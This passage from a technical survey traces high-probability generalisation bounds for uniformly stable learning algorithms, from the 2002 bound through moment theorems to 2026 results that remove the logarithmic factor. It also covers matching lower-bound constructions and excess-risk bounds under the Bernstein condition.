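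One operation reduces the sample size by dividing the $n$ observations into blocks of $n'$. The gap is the average of the block averages, and with the observations outside a block held fixed, the block average is the gap of a stable algorithm trained on $n'$ observations. So a bound for samples of size $n'$ also holds for samples of size $n$, after a union bound over the blocks. This step alone recovers the order of the 2018 result. The 2002 bound for blocks of size $n'$ is of order $\gamma\sqrt{n'}+1/\sqrt{n'}$, which is smallest at $n'=1/\gamma$, where it equals $2\sqrt\gamma$.

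The other operation reduces the range of the losses. At a fixed test point, the loss is a function of the sample that satisfies the bounded-difference condition with constant γ, so by McDiarmid's inequality it rarely falls outside a window of width about $\gamma\sqrt n$ around its mean over samples. This mean does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality controls its contribution to the gap. Subtracting the mean and clamping the rare values outside the window leaves a function with a range of only about $\gamma\sqrt n$.

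The argument alternates the two steps. For $\gamma=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, the window has width 1, which is no restriction. The width falls to 0.5 with blocks of 2,500 observations and to 0.25 with blocks of 625. Each round adds an averaging error equal to the current range divided by the square root of the block size. This error is $1/50=0.02$ in the round with blocks of 2,500 and $0.5/25=0.02$ in the next, so every round adds about $2\gamma$. The number of rounds is proportional to $\ln n$.

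Clamping the losses can shift their mean away from zero. Subtracting the new mean corrects this but may double γ, and over many rounds the bound would grow to γ times $2^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$. Feldman and Vondrák instead let the centre of the window depend on the sample so that the clamped loss keeps mean zero. They proved that replacing one observation moves this centre by at most γ, so the clamped loss has the same stability parameter γ.

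The bound also settled the question that Hardt and colleagues had left open. Once the sequence of picks is fixed, stochastic gradient descent is a deterministic algorithm, and its γ depends on how often it uses any one observation. In 10,000 random picks from 10,000 observations, the probability that some observation appears ten or more times is about 0.001. Requiring the bound to hold with high probability over the picks therefore increases it by at most a logarithmic factor. For $n$ steps of length $1/\sqrt n$, the excess risk is at most of order $\ln n\,\ln^2(n/\delta)/\sqrt n$ with probability $1-\delta$. If the algorithm instead shuffles the data and goes through them in order, it uses each observation exactly once per pass, and the extra factor disappears. However, much less was known about how fast shuffled training reduces the empirical risk.

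### The reduction to weakly dependent terms

Bousquet and colleagues found a shorter proof of a stronger bound in 2020. They began by rewriting the gap. Let $Z_i'$ be a fresh observation and $S^{(i)}$ the sample with $Z_i'$ in place of $Z_i$, as in the argument for the mean gap, and define

$$g_i=E_{Z_i'}\Big[R\big(A(S^{(i)})\big)-\ell\big(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i\big)\Big].$$

The predictor in $g_i$ has not seen $Z_i$, so $Z_i$ serves as a new test point. Three properties follow.

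- If one redraws $Z_i$ and fixes the other observations, $g_i$ has mean zero.
- Replacing any other observation changes the true risk and the loss by at most γ each, so it changes $g_i$ by at most $2\gamma$.
- Since the loss lies between 0 and $M$, $|g_i|\le M$.

Restoring $Z_i$ to the training sample changes each true risk and each loss by at most γ, so $n$ times the gap differs from $\sum_ig_i$ by at most $2\gamma n$.

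For the coin-toss learner from the section on first uses, $g_i$ is simply $(Z_i-\mu)/2$ times the value of $w$ learned without toss $i$.

The terms $g_i$ are not independent, but they are almost uncorrelated. Let $g_i^{(j)}$ be $g_i$ after redrawing observation $j$. For $i\ne j$,

$$E[g_ig_j]=E\Big[\big(g_i-g_i^{(j)}\big)\big(g_j-g_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]\le4\gamma^2.$$

The equality holds because, in each of the three extra products, one factor does not involve one of the two observations $Z_i$ and $Z_j$, and the other factor has mean zero over that same observation. Summing over all pairs bounds the standard deviation of $\sum_ig_i$ by $\sqrt{4\gamma^2n^2+M^2n}$. Divided by $n$, this is 0.022 for $\gamma=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$. The 2002 argument does not use the weak correlation. As Bousquet and colleagues point out, it would give the same bound if the dependent parts of all the $g_i$ were copies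 of a single random variable.

### The moment theorem

They used higher moments to get from the variance to a tail bound. The $L_p$ norm $\|Y\|_p$ is the $p$-th root of the mean of $|Y|^p$. It grows like $\sqrt p$ for a normal variable and like $p$ for a variable whose tail falls only exponentially.

Let $g_1,\dots,g_n$ be functions of independent observations. Assume that each $g_i$ has mean zero when one redraws observation $i$, that its mean given $Z_i$ alone is at most $M$ in absolute value, and that replacing any other observation changes it by at most $c$. Then for every $p\ge2$

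$$\Big\|\sum_ig_i\Big\|_p\le12\sqrt2\,p\,n\,c\,\lceil\log_2n\rceil+4M\sqrt{pn}.$$

With $c=2\gamma$, this is of order $pn\gamma\log n+M\sqrt{pn}$.

The proof halves the index set repeatedly. Suppose $n=2^k$ (otherwise one adds functions equal to zero, which at most doubles the number of terms). Split the indices into two halves, each half into two quarters, and so on down to single indices. Let $B_l(i)$ be the block of size $2^l$ that contains $i$. Define $g_i^l$ as the mean of $g_i$ given $Z_i$ and all observations outside $B_l(i)$. Then $g_i^0$ is $g_i$ itself, and $g_i^k$ is the mean of $g_i$ given $Z_i$ alone. Hence

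$$g_i=E[g_i\mid Z_i]+\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\big(g_i^l-g_i^{l+1}\big).$$

The terms $E[g_i\mid Z_i]$ are independent, have mean zero and are at most $M$ in absolute value. The moment version of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the $L_p$ norm of their sum by $4M\sqrt{pn}$.

At each level $l$, going from $g_i^l$ to $g_i^{l+1}$ averages out the $2^l$ observations in the neighbouring block. Given everything else, the difference between the two is a mean-zero function of these observations with bounded-difference constant $c$. The moment form of McDiarmid's inequality therefore bounds the norm of this difference by $2c\sqrt{p2^l}$.

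Next, add these differences over all $i$ in one block $B$ of size $2^l$. Each depends on its own $Z_i$ and on observations outside $B$, but on no other observation inside $B$. With the outside observations fixed, the $2^l$ differences are therefore independent, and each has mean zero. The Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality, which bounds the moments of a sum of independent centred variables, multiplies the norm of a single term by at most $3\sqrt{2p2^l}$:

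$$3\sqrt{2p2^l}\times2c\sqrt{p2^l}=6\sqrt2\,p\,c\,2^l.$$

There are $2^k/2^l$ such blocks. By the triangle inequality, the whole level contributes at most $6\sqrt2\,pc\,2^k$, which does not depend on $l$. Adding up the $k$ levels introduces the factor $\log n$. For 10,000 observations there are 14 levels, from single indices to two blocks of 8,192, and the proof uses the same bound for each. The triangle inequality allows for all levels, and all blocks within a level, to reach their extremes together.

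This scheme replaces the clamping of 2019, and the triangle inequality replaces the union bound, which had contributed an additional logarithm.

### From moments to tails

Markov's inequality for $|Y|^p$ shows that $|Y|$ exceeds $e\|Y\|_p$ with probability at most $e^{-p}$. Taking $p=\ln(1/\delta)$ turns $p$ into $\ln(1/\delta)$ and $\sqrt p$ into its square root. For δ up to 0.13, so that $p\ge2$, the gap is therefore with probability at least $1-\delta$ at most

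$$e\left(2\gamma+24\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\lceil\log_2n\rceil\ln\frac1\delta+4M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right).$$

Bousquet and colleagues replaced the $\ln(n/\delta)$ in the 2019 bound with $\ln(1/\delta)$. They also recovered the 2018 bound, up to a factor $\sqrt{\ln n}$, because the sum $\sum_ig_i$ never exceeds $nM$, and the smaller of $n\gamma p\log n$ and $nM$ is at most the square root of their product, $n\sqrt{\gamma Mp\log n}$.

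The constants are large. The table gives the bounds on the gap for $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.01$.

| Bound | $n=10^4$ | $n=10^6$ | $n=10^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2018, mean square with Chebyshev's inequality | 0.42 | 0.042 | 0.0004 |
| 2018, tail bound | 2.9 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 2019 | 144 | 30 | 0.80 |
| 2020 | 60 | 8.5 | 0.14 |

At $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, the 2019 bound falls below 1 only beyond about six billion observations, and the 2020 bound beyond about 130 million. At this δ, Chebyshev's inequality gives the smallest value throughout, but its margin grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$, so the 2020 bound becomes smaller when δ is tiny, such as $10^{-8}$ at $n=10{,}000$. Such small values matter when someone trains many models and wants all the bounds to hold at once, for example when choosing among many settings by training error.

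Bounds on the gap are not useful for an algorithm that fits its training data perfectly, because the gap then equals the true risk. For such algorithms, Bousquet and colleagues propose using the leave-one-out error instead, and a similar reduction to terms $g_i$ works for it. The definition of stability must then exclude test points that are also in the training sample. They say that proving non-trivial stability for realistic algorithms of this kind needs more work.

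### The lower bound on the sign cube

Is the moment theorem as strong as possible? Bousquet and colleagues tested it on independent fair signs $Z_i=\pm1$, with

$$g_i=MZ_i+\frac c2\,Z_i\sum_{j\ne i}Z_j.$$

These functions satisfy the three assumptions. With $S=\sum_iZ_i$, their sum is

$$\sum_ig_i=MS+\frac c2\big(S^2-n\big).$$

For $p\le n$, the norm of $S$ is of order $\sqrt{pn}$, so $S^2$ contributes a term of order $pn$. The norm of the sum is therefore at least a constant times $pnc+M\sqrt{pn}$, once $p$ exceeds some constant. This matches the theorem except for the factor $\log n$. The linear growth in $p$ is unavoidable under these assumptions, and so is the resulting factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ in place of its square root.

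Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the factor $\log n$ can be removed for $p>2$, as it can for the variance. (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that it can.)

They also asked whether any uniformly stable algorithm with a bounded loss has a gap as large as the lower bound. The sign example does not settle this, because its $g_i$ can be as large as $M+c(n-1)/2$, which for $c=1/\sqrt n$ is far above the range of the loss. For a fair coin, the $g_i$ of the coin-toss learner without its cut-off are exactly the functions above with $M=0$ and $c=0.01$. The gap is then $50\bar Z^2$, and its margin grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\delta)$, from 0.033 at $\delta=0.01$ to 0.12 at $\delta=10^{-6}$, but the loss can leave the interval from 0 to 1. With the cut-off, the margins are 0.013 and 0.024, which is the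 slower growth of a normal tail.

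## The question of the remaining logarithm, 2020 to 2026

The 2020 bound on the generalisation gap has a stability term of order $\gamma\ln n\ln(1/\delta)$. Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the factor $\ln n$ can be removed, that is, whether every uniformly stable algorithm with losses between 0 and $M$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and some universal constant $C$,

$$|R(A(S))-\hat R(A(S))|\le C\left(\gamma\ln\frac1\delta+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right).$$

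In May 2026, *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* still described the 2020 bound, with its $\ln n$, as the latest refinement under uniform stability. In August, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved that the answer is yes.

Their theorem concerns the sum $\sum_ig_i$ to which the 2020 paper had reduced the problem. Under the same conditions, where $c$ limits the effect on $g_i$ of replacing any other observation, it states that for every $p\ge2$

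$$\Big\|\sum_ig_i\Big\|_p\le16\,pnc+M\sqrt{2pn}.$$

For 10,000 observations, the coefficient of $pnc$ was 238 in the 2020 theorem. With $c=2\gamma$, the new theorem bounds the $L_p$ norm of the gap by $33p\gamma+M\sqrt{2p/n}$. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R(A(S))-\hat R(A(S))|\le e\left(33\gamma\ln\frac{e^2}\delta+M\sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac{e^2}\delta}\right).$$

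### Fixed points of a random map

The proof splits each $g_i$ into $k_i=E[g_i\mid Z_i]$ and a remainder $h_i=g_i-k_i$. The $k_i$ are independent and have mean zero, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds the norm of their sum by $M\sqrt{2pn}$. The remainder has mean zero over $Z_i$ when the other observations are fixed, and over the other observations when $Z_i$ is fixed. The 2020 proof bounded the remainders separately at each of about $\log_2n$ scales and added the bounds, which produced the logarithm.

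Suppose first that the observations are $n$ independent fair signs $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$. Since $h_i$ has mean zero over $\varepsilon_i$, it has the form $\varepsilon_iq_i$, where $q_i$ depends only on the other $n-1$ signs. Flipping one of those signs changes $q_i$ by at most $c$. A random choice of those signs differs from any given one in $(n-1)/2$ positions on average. Since $q_i$ also has mean zero, $|q_i|$ is at most $(n-1)c/2$.

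Let $F=\sum_ih_i$ and $s=\kappa/(nc)$ with $\kappa=1/(2e+2)$, about 0.134. If $E[e^{s|F|}]$ is at most some number that does not depend on $n$, then $\|F\|_p$ is of order $p/s$, which is of order $pnc$ as required. The exponential does not split into independent factors, but for $|x|\le1/4$ it satisfies $e^x\le\sqrt{1+2x}\,e^{4x^2}$. Applying this to every $sh_i$ and then using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

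$$E[e^{sF}]\le\Big(E\prod_i(1+2sh_i)\Big)^{1/2}\Big(E\,e^{8s^2\sum_ih_i^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The second factor is easy to bound. The square root of $\sum_ih_i^2$ has mean at most $nc/2$, and reversing one sign changes it by at most $c\sqrt{n-1}$. By McDiarmid's inequality, its fluctuations are also of order $nc$. Multiplying by $s$ makes both the mean and the fluctuations of order 1.

With $a_i=2sq_i$, the product in the first factor is $\prod_i(1+\varepsilon_ia_i)$, where $|a_i|\le\kappa$. Its mean would be 1 if the $a_i$ were constants, but each $a_i$ depends on all the other signs. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen found the mean by counting the fixed points of a random map. They draw independent $U_1,\dots,U_n$ uniformly from $[-1,1]$ and map a sign vector $x$ to the vector whose $i$-th entry is $+1$ if $U_i\le a_i(x)$ and $-1$ otherwise. This entry equals $x_i$ with probability $(1+x_ia_i(x))/2$,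 so $x$ is a fixed point with probability $2^{-n}\prod_i(1+x_ia_i(x))$. Summing over all $2^n$ sign vectors shows that the expected number of fixed points equals the mean of the product.

It remains to show that a second fixed point is unlikely to accompany a first. Let $x$ and $y$ differ in $r$ signs. If both are fixed points, then at each of these $r$ positions $U_i$ lies between $a_i(x)$ and $a_i(y)$. The function $a_i$ ignores sign $i$ and changes by at most $2\kappa/n$ for each of the other $r-1$ signs, so this interval has length at most $2\kappa(r-1)/n$. Hence

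$$P(y\text{ fixed}\mid x\text{ fixed})\le\left(\frac{2\kappa(r-1)}{(1-\kappa)n}\right)^r.$$

There are at most $(en/r)^r$ vectors $y$ at distance $r$ from $x$. Multiplying the two expressions cancels $n$ and leaves at most $0.845^r/e$. The sum over $r\ge2$ converges, so for every $n$ there are on average fewer than 1.7 other fixed points per fixed point. If $N$ is the number of fixed points, then $E[N(N-1)]\le1.7\,E[N]$, and since $N\le1+N(N-1)/2$, the mean of $N$ is below 7. The bound has no logarithm because the argument does not sum over scales.

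### From signs to arbitrary observations

To extend the result to any distribution, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give every observation an independent copy and use a fair random sign to choose one from each pair. Once the pairs are fixed, only the signs are random. Switching observation $i$ to its copy changes $h_i$, and half of this change, the half-difference, is multiplied by $-1$ when sign $i$ flips, as on the cube. Because $h_i$ has mean zero over $Z_i$, the norm of $\sum_ih_i$ is at most twice the norm of the sum of the half-differences.

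The half-difference has mean zero over sign $i$, but for a particular set of pairs its mean over the other signs is $\varepsilon_ib_i$, where $b_i$ may be non-zero. Subtracting $\varepsilon_ib_i$ restores the double centring, and the bound for the cube then applies with a constant below 7. Each $b_i$ is a function of the other pairs that has mean zero and changes by at most $c$ when one of them changes. Applying McDiarmid's inequality twice, once for the $b_i$ and once for the signs, bounds the norm of the sum of the subtracted terms, $\sum_i\varepsilon_ib_i$, by $pnc$. The two bounds together give the constant $2(7+1)=16$.

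### Vector-valued functions and unequal sensitivities

In November 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen published a more general theorem with a different proof. The functions $h_i$ may now take values in a Hilbert space, a vector space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions. This covers gradients, which have one coordinate for each parameter. Each pair of observations also gets its own constant: replacing observation $j$ changes $h_i$ by at most $\gamma_{ij}$ in length. If $\Omega$ is the matrix of these sensitivities, with zeros on the diagonal, then for doubly centred $h_i$ and every $p\ge2$

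$$\Big\|\sum_ih_i\Big\|_p\le15\,p\,\|\Omega\|_F,\qquad\|\Omega\|_F=\Big(\sum_{i\ne j}\gamma_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The norm on the left is the $L_p$ norm of the vector's length, and $\|\Omega\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. If every sensitivity equals $c$, the right-hand side is at most $15pnc$, so the theorem implies the August result with a slightly better constant.

By duality, the $L_p$ norm of the sum is its largest mean inner product with a function $f$ of the sample whose $L_q$ norm is at most 1, where $q=p/(p-1)$. A decomposition that Hoeffding introduced in 1948 writes any function of independent observations as a sum of pieces, one for each group of observations. Each piece depends only on its group and averages to zero over each member. By double centring, $h_i$ has pieces only for groups that contain $i$ and at least one other observation. For a group of size $m$, the changes in the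 piece from replacing each of the $m-1$ others, averaged over the replacement value and weighted by $1/(m-1)$, sum to the piece itself. The inner product therefore becomes a sum over pairs $(i,j)$. Each term combines the change in $h_i$ when observation $j$ changes, which is at most $\gamma_{ij}$, with a weighted second difference of $f$ in observations $i$ and $j$.

To handle all pairs at once, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen draw a pair at random with probability $\gamma_{ij}^2/\|\Omega\|_F^2$ and take a rescaled second difference of $f$ for that pair. This defines a single operator on functions $f$ that does not increase the root mean square, whatever the number of pairs.

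For large $p$ the exponent $q$ is close to 1, where a bound on the root mean square is not enough. The third step shows that the operator's output exceeds a level $t$ with probability at most $5/t$ times the mean length of $f$. The proof splits $f$ into a part with a small mean square and a part that comes from a function $u$ equal to zero on most samples. The second difference of $u$ for the drawn pair involves only four samples: the original, one with $i$ replaced, one with $j$ replaced, and one with both replaced. The probability that this difference is non-zero is therefore at most four times the probability that $u$ is non-zero. A union bound over all pairs would have introduced a factor of order $n^2$. Interpolating between the two estimates, by a theorem of Józef Marcinkiewicz, gives a bound on the $L_q$ norm with a constant that grows like $1/(q-1)=p-1$, which is the source of the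 factor $p$ in the theorem.

The last step returns from this operator to the weights $1/(m-1)$, which costs a factor of 2, and applies duality.

When $p=2$, the largest possible norm lies between $\|\Omega\|_F/2$ and $\|\Omega\|_F$ for every matrix, so the dependence on $\|\Omega\|_F$ is right up to a constant factor. The linear growth in $p$ is necessary when all sensitivities are equal and $p\le n$, but not for every matrix. For example, if only $\gamma_{12}$ is non-zero, the sum never exceeds $\gamma_{12}$.

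### Variance, gradients and random seeds

For a stable algorithm, let $\gamma_j$ be the most that replacing observation $j$ can change the loss at any test point, and let $\gamma_{\mathrm{rms}}$ be the root mean square of these numbers. The November theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R-\hat R|\le84\,\gamma_{\mathrm{rms}}\ln\frac{e^2}\delta+2\sqrt{\frac{v\ln(e^2/\delta)}n}+\frac{4M\ln(e^2/\delta)}n,$$

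where $v$ is the variance of the learned predictor's loss on new data. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 observations carry a large weight in training and have $\gamma_j=0.01$, while the others have 0.0001. Then $\gamma_{\mathrm{rms}}$ is 0.001, ten times smaller than the uniform stability constant. Jun Fan and Yunwen Lei had allowed unequal sensitivities in 2024, with a factor $\ln n$, and had asked whether it could go.

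Maurer's bound for ridge regression already contained a variance, but it required a smooth problem and a fairly large $\lambda$. The new bound requires only uniform stability. For losses between 0 and $M$, $v$ is at most $R(M-R)$, so the middle term is small for a predictor with a small true risk. With $v=0.01$, $\gamma=1/n$ and $\delta=0.01$, the new bound at a million observations is 0.0011, while the 2002 bound is 0.0046. At 10,000 observations the 2002 bound is smaller, at 0.046 compared with 0.063 for the new one.

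When the training loss is not convex, an optimiser may find a point where the training gradient is small without finding the minimum, and it is useful to know whether the gradient of the true risk is small there too. The same inequality bounds the length of the difference between the two gradients. In it, $\gamma$ limits the change in the gradient at a test point, $M$ bounds the gradient's length, and $v$ is the gradient's variance. The number of parameters does not appear. A bound that Bowei Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 had the mean squared length of the gradient instead of $v$, which is much larger than $v$ when the gradients on all observations are long but nearly equal.

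For a randomised algorithm, the loss at a test point is a function of the random seed, and such functions also form a Hilbert space. The stability condition then concerns the root mean square, over seeds, of the change in the loss. In one pass of stochastic gradient descent on smooth convex losses, with $n$ random picks, two runs on samples that differ in one observation move apart only when that observation is picked. It is picked once on average, and the root mean square number of picks is 1.4, whereas the 2019 argument had to allow for the most frequently picked observation. The new guarantee holds with high probability over the sample, but only for the root mean square gap over seeds, not for the gap of a particular run.

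### Learners that attain the bound

The sign example of 2020 left open whether an upper bound without a logarithm could still be too large for actual learners with bounded losses. In the same year, Qinghua Liu and Zhou Lu constructed a stable learner with a bounded loss whose gap is of order $\gamma+M/\sqrt n$ with constant probability, so both terms are necessary at a fixed $\delta$. Their example left open how the gap must grow as $\delta$ shrinks.

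The answer came from Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, which appeared in August. There are universal constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ such that, for all large $n$ and every $\gamma\le M$, some $\gamma$-stable learner with losses between 0 and $M$ satisfies

$$P\left(R-\hat R\ge c_1\min\Big\{M,\ \gamma p+M\sqrt{p/n}\Big\}\right)\ge e^{-p}\qquad\text{for all }p\text{ from }1\text{ to }c_0n.$$

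With $p=\ln(1/\delta)$ this has the same form as the upper bound.

Dewasurendra explains why the obvious construction fails. Let the observations be fair signs with sum $T$, and let the learner make predictions of size $\gamma T$. With a linear loss the gap is $\gamma T^2/n$, which reaches order $\gamma p$ with probability about $e^{-p}$. The predictions then have size $\gamma\sqrt{np}$, but a bounded loss forces the learner to cut them off at about $M$. The cut-off takes effect once $p$ exceeds $M^2/(\gamma^2n)$, the same point at which $\gamma p$ would exceed $M\sqrt{p/n}$. This is also why the margin of the coin-toss learner with its cut-off grew only like that of a normal variable.

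The new learner avoids large predictions by using a huge number of features. Each observation has an independent fair sign for each feature, and the learner sums each feature's signs over the sample. A feature whose total is well below $n/4$ has weight zero. As the total approaches $n/4$, the weight rises by $\gamma/2$ per unit up to a cap of order $\gamma p$. Replacing one observation changes each total by at most 2, and therefore each weight by at most $\gamma$. The loss at a test point depends only on the largest weight among the features positive there and the largest among those negative there, so changes in many weights do not accumulate.

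The sum of a single feature over the $n$ training observations reaches $n/4$ with probability exponentially small in $n$. Dewasurendra includes so many features that some feature's sum does so with probability of order $e^{-p/2}$. That feature is positive for at least 5/8 of the training observations but for only half of new ones. The learner lowers the loss where the feature is positive, so the training error falls below the true risk by an amount of order $\gamma p$. One learner covers all values of $p$ by using groups of features with different caps, each cap four times the previous one. Two more components give the rest of the bound. A memory of the training observations gives a gap of order $\gamma$ in nearly every sample, and an independent sign in the loss gives the ordinary sampling fluctuation.

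Dewasurendra used language-model tools to help with the proofs, and also checked the stability of the construction by enumerating every case for three observations. With $\gamma=0.2$, the largest possible change in the loss was exactly 0.2.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gave a related construction in November that works for every $n$ and every $p\ge1$, with the explicit constant $c_1=1/256$. It uses features that are only pairwise independent, so $2^n$ possible observations are enough. Up to constants, the worst possible $L_p$ norm of the gap is therefore $\min\{M,\gamma p+M\sqrt{p/n}\}$.

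These learners are artificial. For $n=10{,}000$, Dewasurendra's mechanism needs more than $10^{67}$ features. The lower bounds therefore do not imply that ridge regression or stochastic gradient descent has a gap of this size. They do limit the guarantees commonly obtained by computing $\gamma$ for an algorithm and inserting it in a general theorem. No theorem that uses only $\gamma$ and $M$ can replace $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$ with a term of smaller order, so a better guarantee for a particular algorithm has to use more information about it.

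### Order and constants

The 2026 bounds have the optimal order, but at realistic sample sizes their constants matter as much as the order does. The table compares the bounds on the gap for $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.01$. The November row uses the largest possible variance, 1/4.

| Bound | $n=10^4$ | $n=4\times10^4$ | $n=10^6$ | $n=10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
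| 2018, mean square with Chebyshev's inequality | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.042 | 0.0042 |
| 2018, tail bound | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 2020 | 60 | 34 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| August 2026 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| November 2026 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.56 | 0.056 |

The August bound equals about $602/\sqrt n$ here. Below roughly 40,000 observations it is larger than the 2002 bound, although neither says anything there, since the gap cannot exceed 1. It drops below 1 at about 360,000 observations, where the 2020 bound needed about 130 million. (The proof also allows $p=\ln(1/\delta)$ in Markov's inequality when δ is at most 0.13, which lowers the value at a million observations from 0.60 to 0.41.)

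Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the 2018 mean-square bound still gives the smallest value in every column. The August bound is smaller only when $\delta$ is below about one in 80,000. For such $\delta$, both bounds exceed 1 unless the sample has more than about a million observations.

If $\gamma=1/n$, the August bound is always larger than the 2002 bound. Both are of order $1/\sqrt n$, but the 2002 bound has the smaller constant, by a factor of about 2.2 for large samples. Since all these bounds can be computed before seeing the data, one may use the smallest.

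The August bound compares somewhat better on the excess risk of regularised learning, where one can choose $\lambda$ to suit the bound. In the earlier setting, with $L=1$ and parameters in a ball of radius 1, it guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.63 at $n=10{,}000$, compared with 0.39 for the 2002 bound. However, it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and is the smaller of the two beyond about 76,000 observations. At a million observations, the August bound is 0.063 and the 2002 bound is 0.117, while Chebyshev's inequality gives about 0.030.

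An upper bound of optimal order can still be far larger than the lower bound. For a million observations, $\gamma=0.001$ and $\delta=0.01$, the November lower bound guarantees that some learner has a gap of at least 0.000026, while the November upper bound is 0.56, about 21,000 times as large. Even Chebyshev's bound, 0.042, is 1,600 times the lower bound. Neither proof was optimised for constants, so these factors probably come more from the proofs than from the learners.

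### Excess risk and the Bernstein condition

A general bound on the gap must include the sampling term $M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, because this term is present even for an algorithm that ignores its data and has $\gamma=0$. The excess risk can shrink faster, because the sampling errors of the learned parameters $\hat w$ and the best ones, $w^*$, nearly cancel if the two have nearly the same loss on most observations.

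The Bernstein condition makes this precise. It holds with constant $B$ if, for every $w$ in the class,

$$E\big[(\ell(w,Z)-\ell(w^*,Z))^2\big]\le B\,\big(R(w)-R(w^*)\big).$$

A predictor that is almost as good as the best one must then have almost the same losses. If there are several best predictors, a version due to Koltchinskii lets $w^*$ depend on $w$. A simple example of failure is the choice between predicting "heads" and "tails" for a coin that shows heads with probability 0.505. The excess risk of "tails" is only 0.01, but the two zero-one losses differ on every toss, so $B$ is 100. As the coin becomes fairer, $B$ grows without limit.

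The condition holds when every loss is $L$-Lipschitz and $\lambda$-strongly convex. The left-hand side is then at most $L^2\|w-w^*\|^2$ and the excess risk is at least $(\lambda/2)\|w-w^*\|^2$, so $B=2L^2/\lambda$ suffices.

For empirical risk minimisation with such losses, the mean excess risk is at most of order $L^2/(\lambda n)$. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan asked in 2009 whether a bound of order $1/n$ also holds with high probability. Markov's inequality only gives $L^2/(\lambda n\delta)$. Uniform bounds over the class, which usually supply high-probability guarantees, fail for this problem even if one restricts them to predictors near the best one. The problem stayed open until Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, used stability instead. They proved that under the Bernstein condition a $\gamma$-stable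 empirical risk minimiser satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat w)-R(w^*)\le C\left(\gamma\ln n+\frac{M+B}n\right)\ln\frac1\delta.$$

For strongly convex Lipschitz losses the right-hand side becomes a constant times $L^2\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$.

Let $\bar\ell(z)$ be the loss at $z$ averaged over all training samples that the algorithm might have received. This function does not depend on the actual sample, so the difference between its mean and its sample average is an average of independent centred terms. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy showed that the generalisation gap differs from this average by a term whose $L_p$ norm is of order $\gamma p\ln n$. They then subtracted the loss of $w^*$ and applied Bernstein's inequality to the average. The Bernstein condition bounds the variance in that inequality by the excess risk.

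They also proved a result without the Bernstein condition for algorithms with a small training error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk is at most twice the empirical risk plus a term of order $(\gamma\ln n+M/n)\ln(1/\delta)$, with no $1/\sqrt n$ term. They caution, however, that fitting the data more closely can make an algorithm less stable.

The November 2026 paper removes the logarithm from the excess-risk bounds. For strongly convex Lipschitz losses it gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

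$$R(\hat w)-R(w^*)\le\frac{1310\,L^2}{\lambda n}\ln\frac{e^2}\delta+L\sqrt{\frac{2\Delta}\lambda},$$

where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the training error of $\hat w$ exceeds the minimum. This answers the question of 2009 completely. The proof does not use the stability of $\hat w$. It considers the smallest training error in the class as a function of the sample and shows that its second differences are of order $L^2/(\lambda n^2)$. The smallest training error is thus nearly additive, in the sense of Maurer's interaction functional, and the Hilbert-space theorem bounds the part that is not additive. The argument only requires the training error to grow at least quadratically with the distance from the set of its minimisers. There may be many minimisers, and the bound holds for all of them at once.

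Here too the constant limits the practical gain. By the stability argument, the mean excess risk of the exact minimiser is at most $2L^2/(\lambda n)$, so Markov's inequality gives a bound of $200L^2/(\lambda n)$ at $\delta=0.01$. The new bound is about $8{,}650L^2/(\lambda n)$ at the same $\delta$, and is smaller than the Markov bound only when $\delta$ is below about one in 7,000.

The last term of the bound determines how precisely one has to minimise the training error. This term stays at order $1/n$ only if $\Delta$ is of order $1/n^2$. Gradient descent on non-smooth losses reaches this after about $n^2$ steps, which is 100 million for 10,000 observations, and each step uses the whole sample. For smooth losses, a number of steps proportional to $\ln n$ is enough.

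Strong convexity alone does not guarantee a rate faster than $1/n$. When least squares estimates a single mean, the excess risk is $(\bar Y-\mu)^2$, and its expected value is exactly $v/n$, where $v$ is the variance of one observation. A faster rate is possible if the gradients of the losses on different observations nearly agree at the best parameters. For smooth losses, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove a bound with one term proportional to the variance of these gradients divided by $n$ and another of order $1/n^2$. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which does not require convexity and says that the excess training error at any point is at most a constant times the squared length of the gradient there.

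Zhu and colleagues stated a similar theorem in 2025, but Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give counterexamples to it. Its proof wrongly assumes that the training error has only one minimiser under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. There can be many, and changing one observation in the sample may lead the algorithm to a distant minimiser. In a three-dimensional example, the gradients at a test point then differ by $2-1/n$, while the 2025 paper claimed a difference of at most $100/n$. In a second example, with constrained parameters, the best risk is zero and the claimed bound on the excess risk tends to zero, but the excess risk is at least 1/2 for every sample.

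## Functions with rare or unbounded changes, 2002 to 2026

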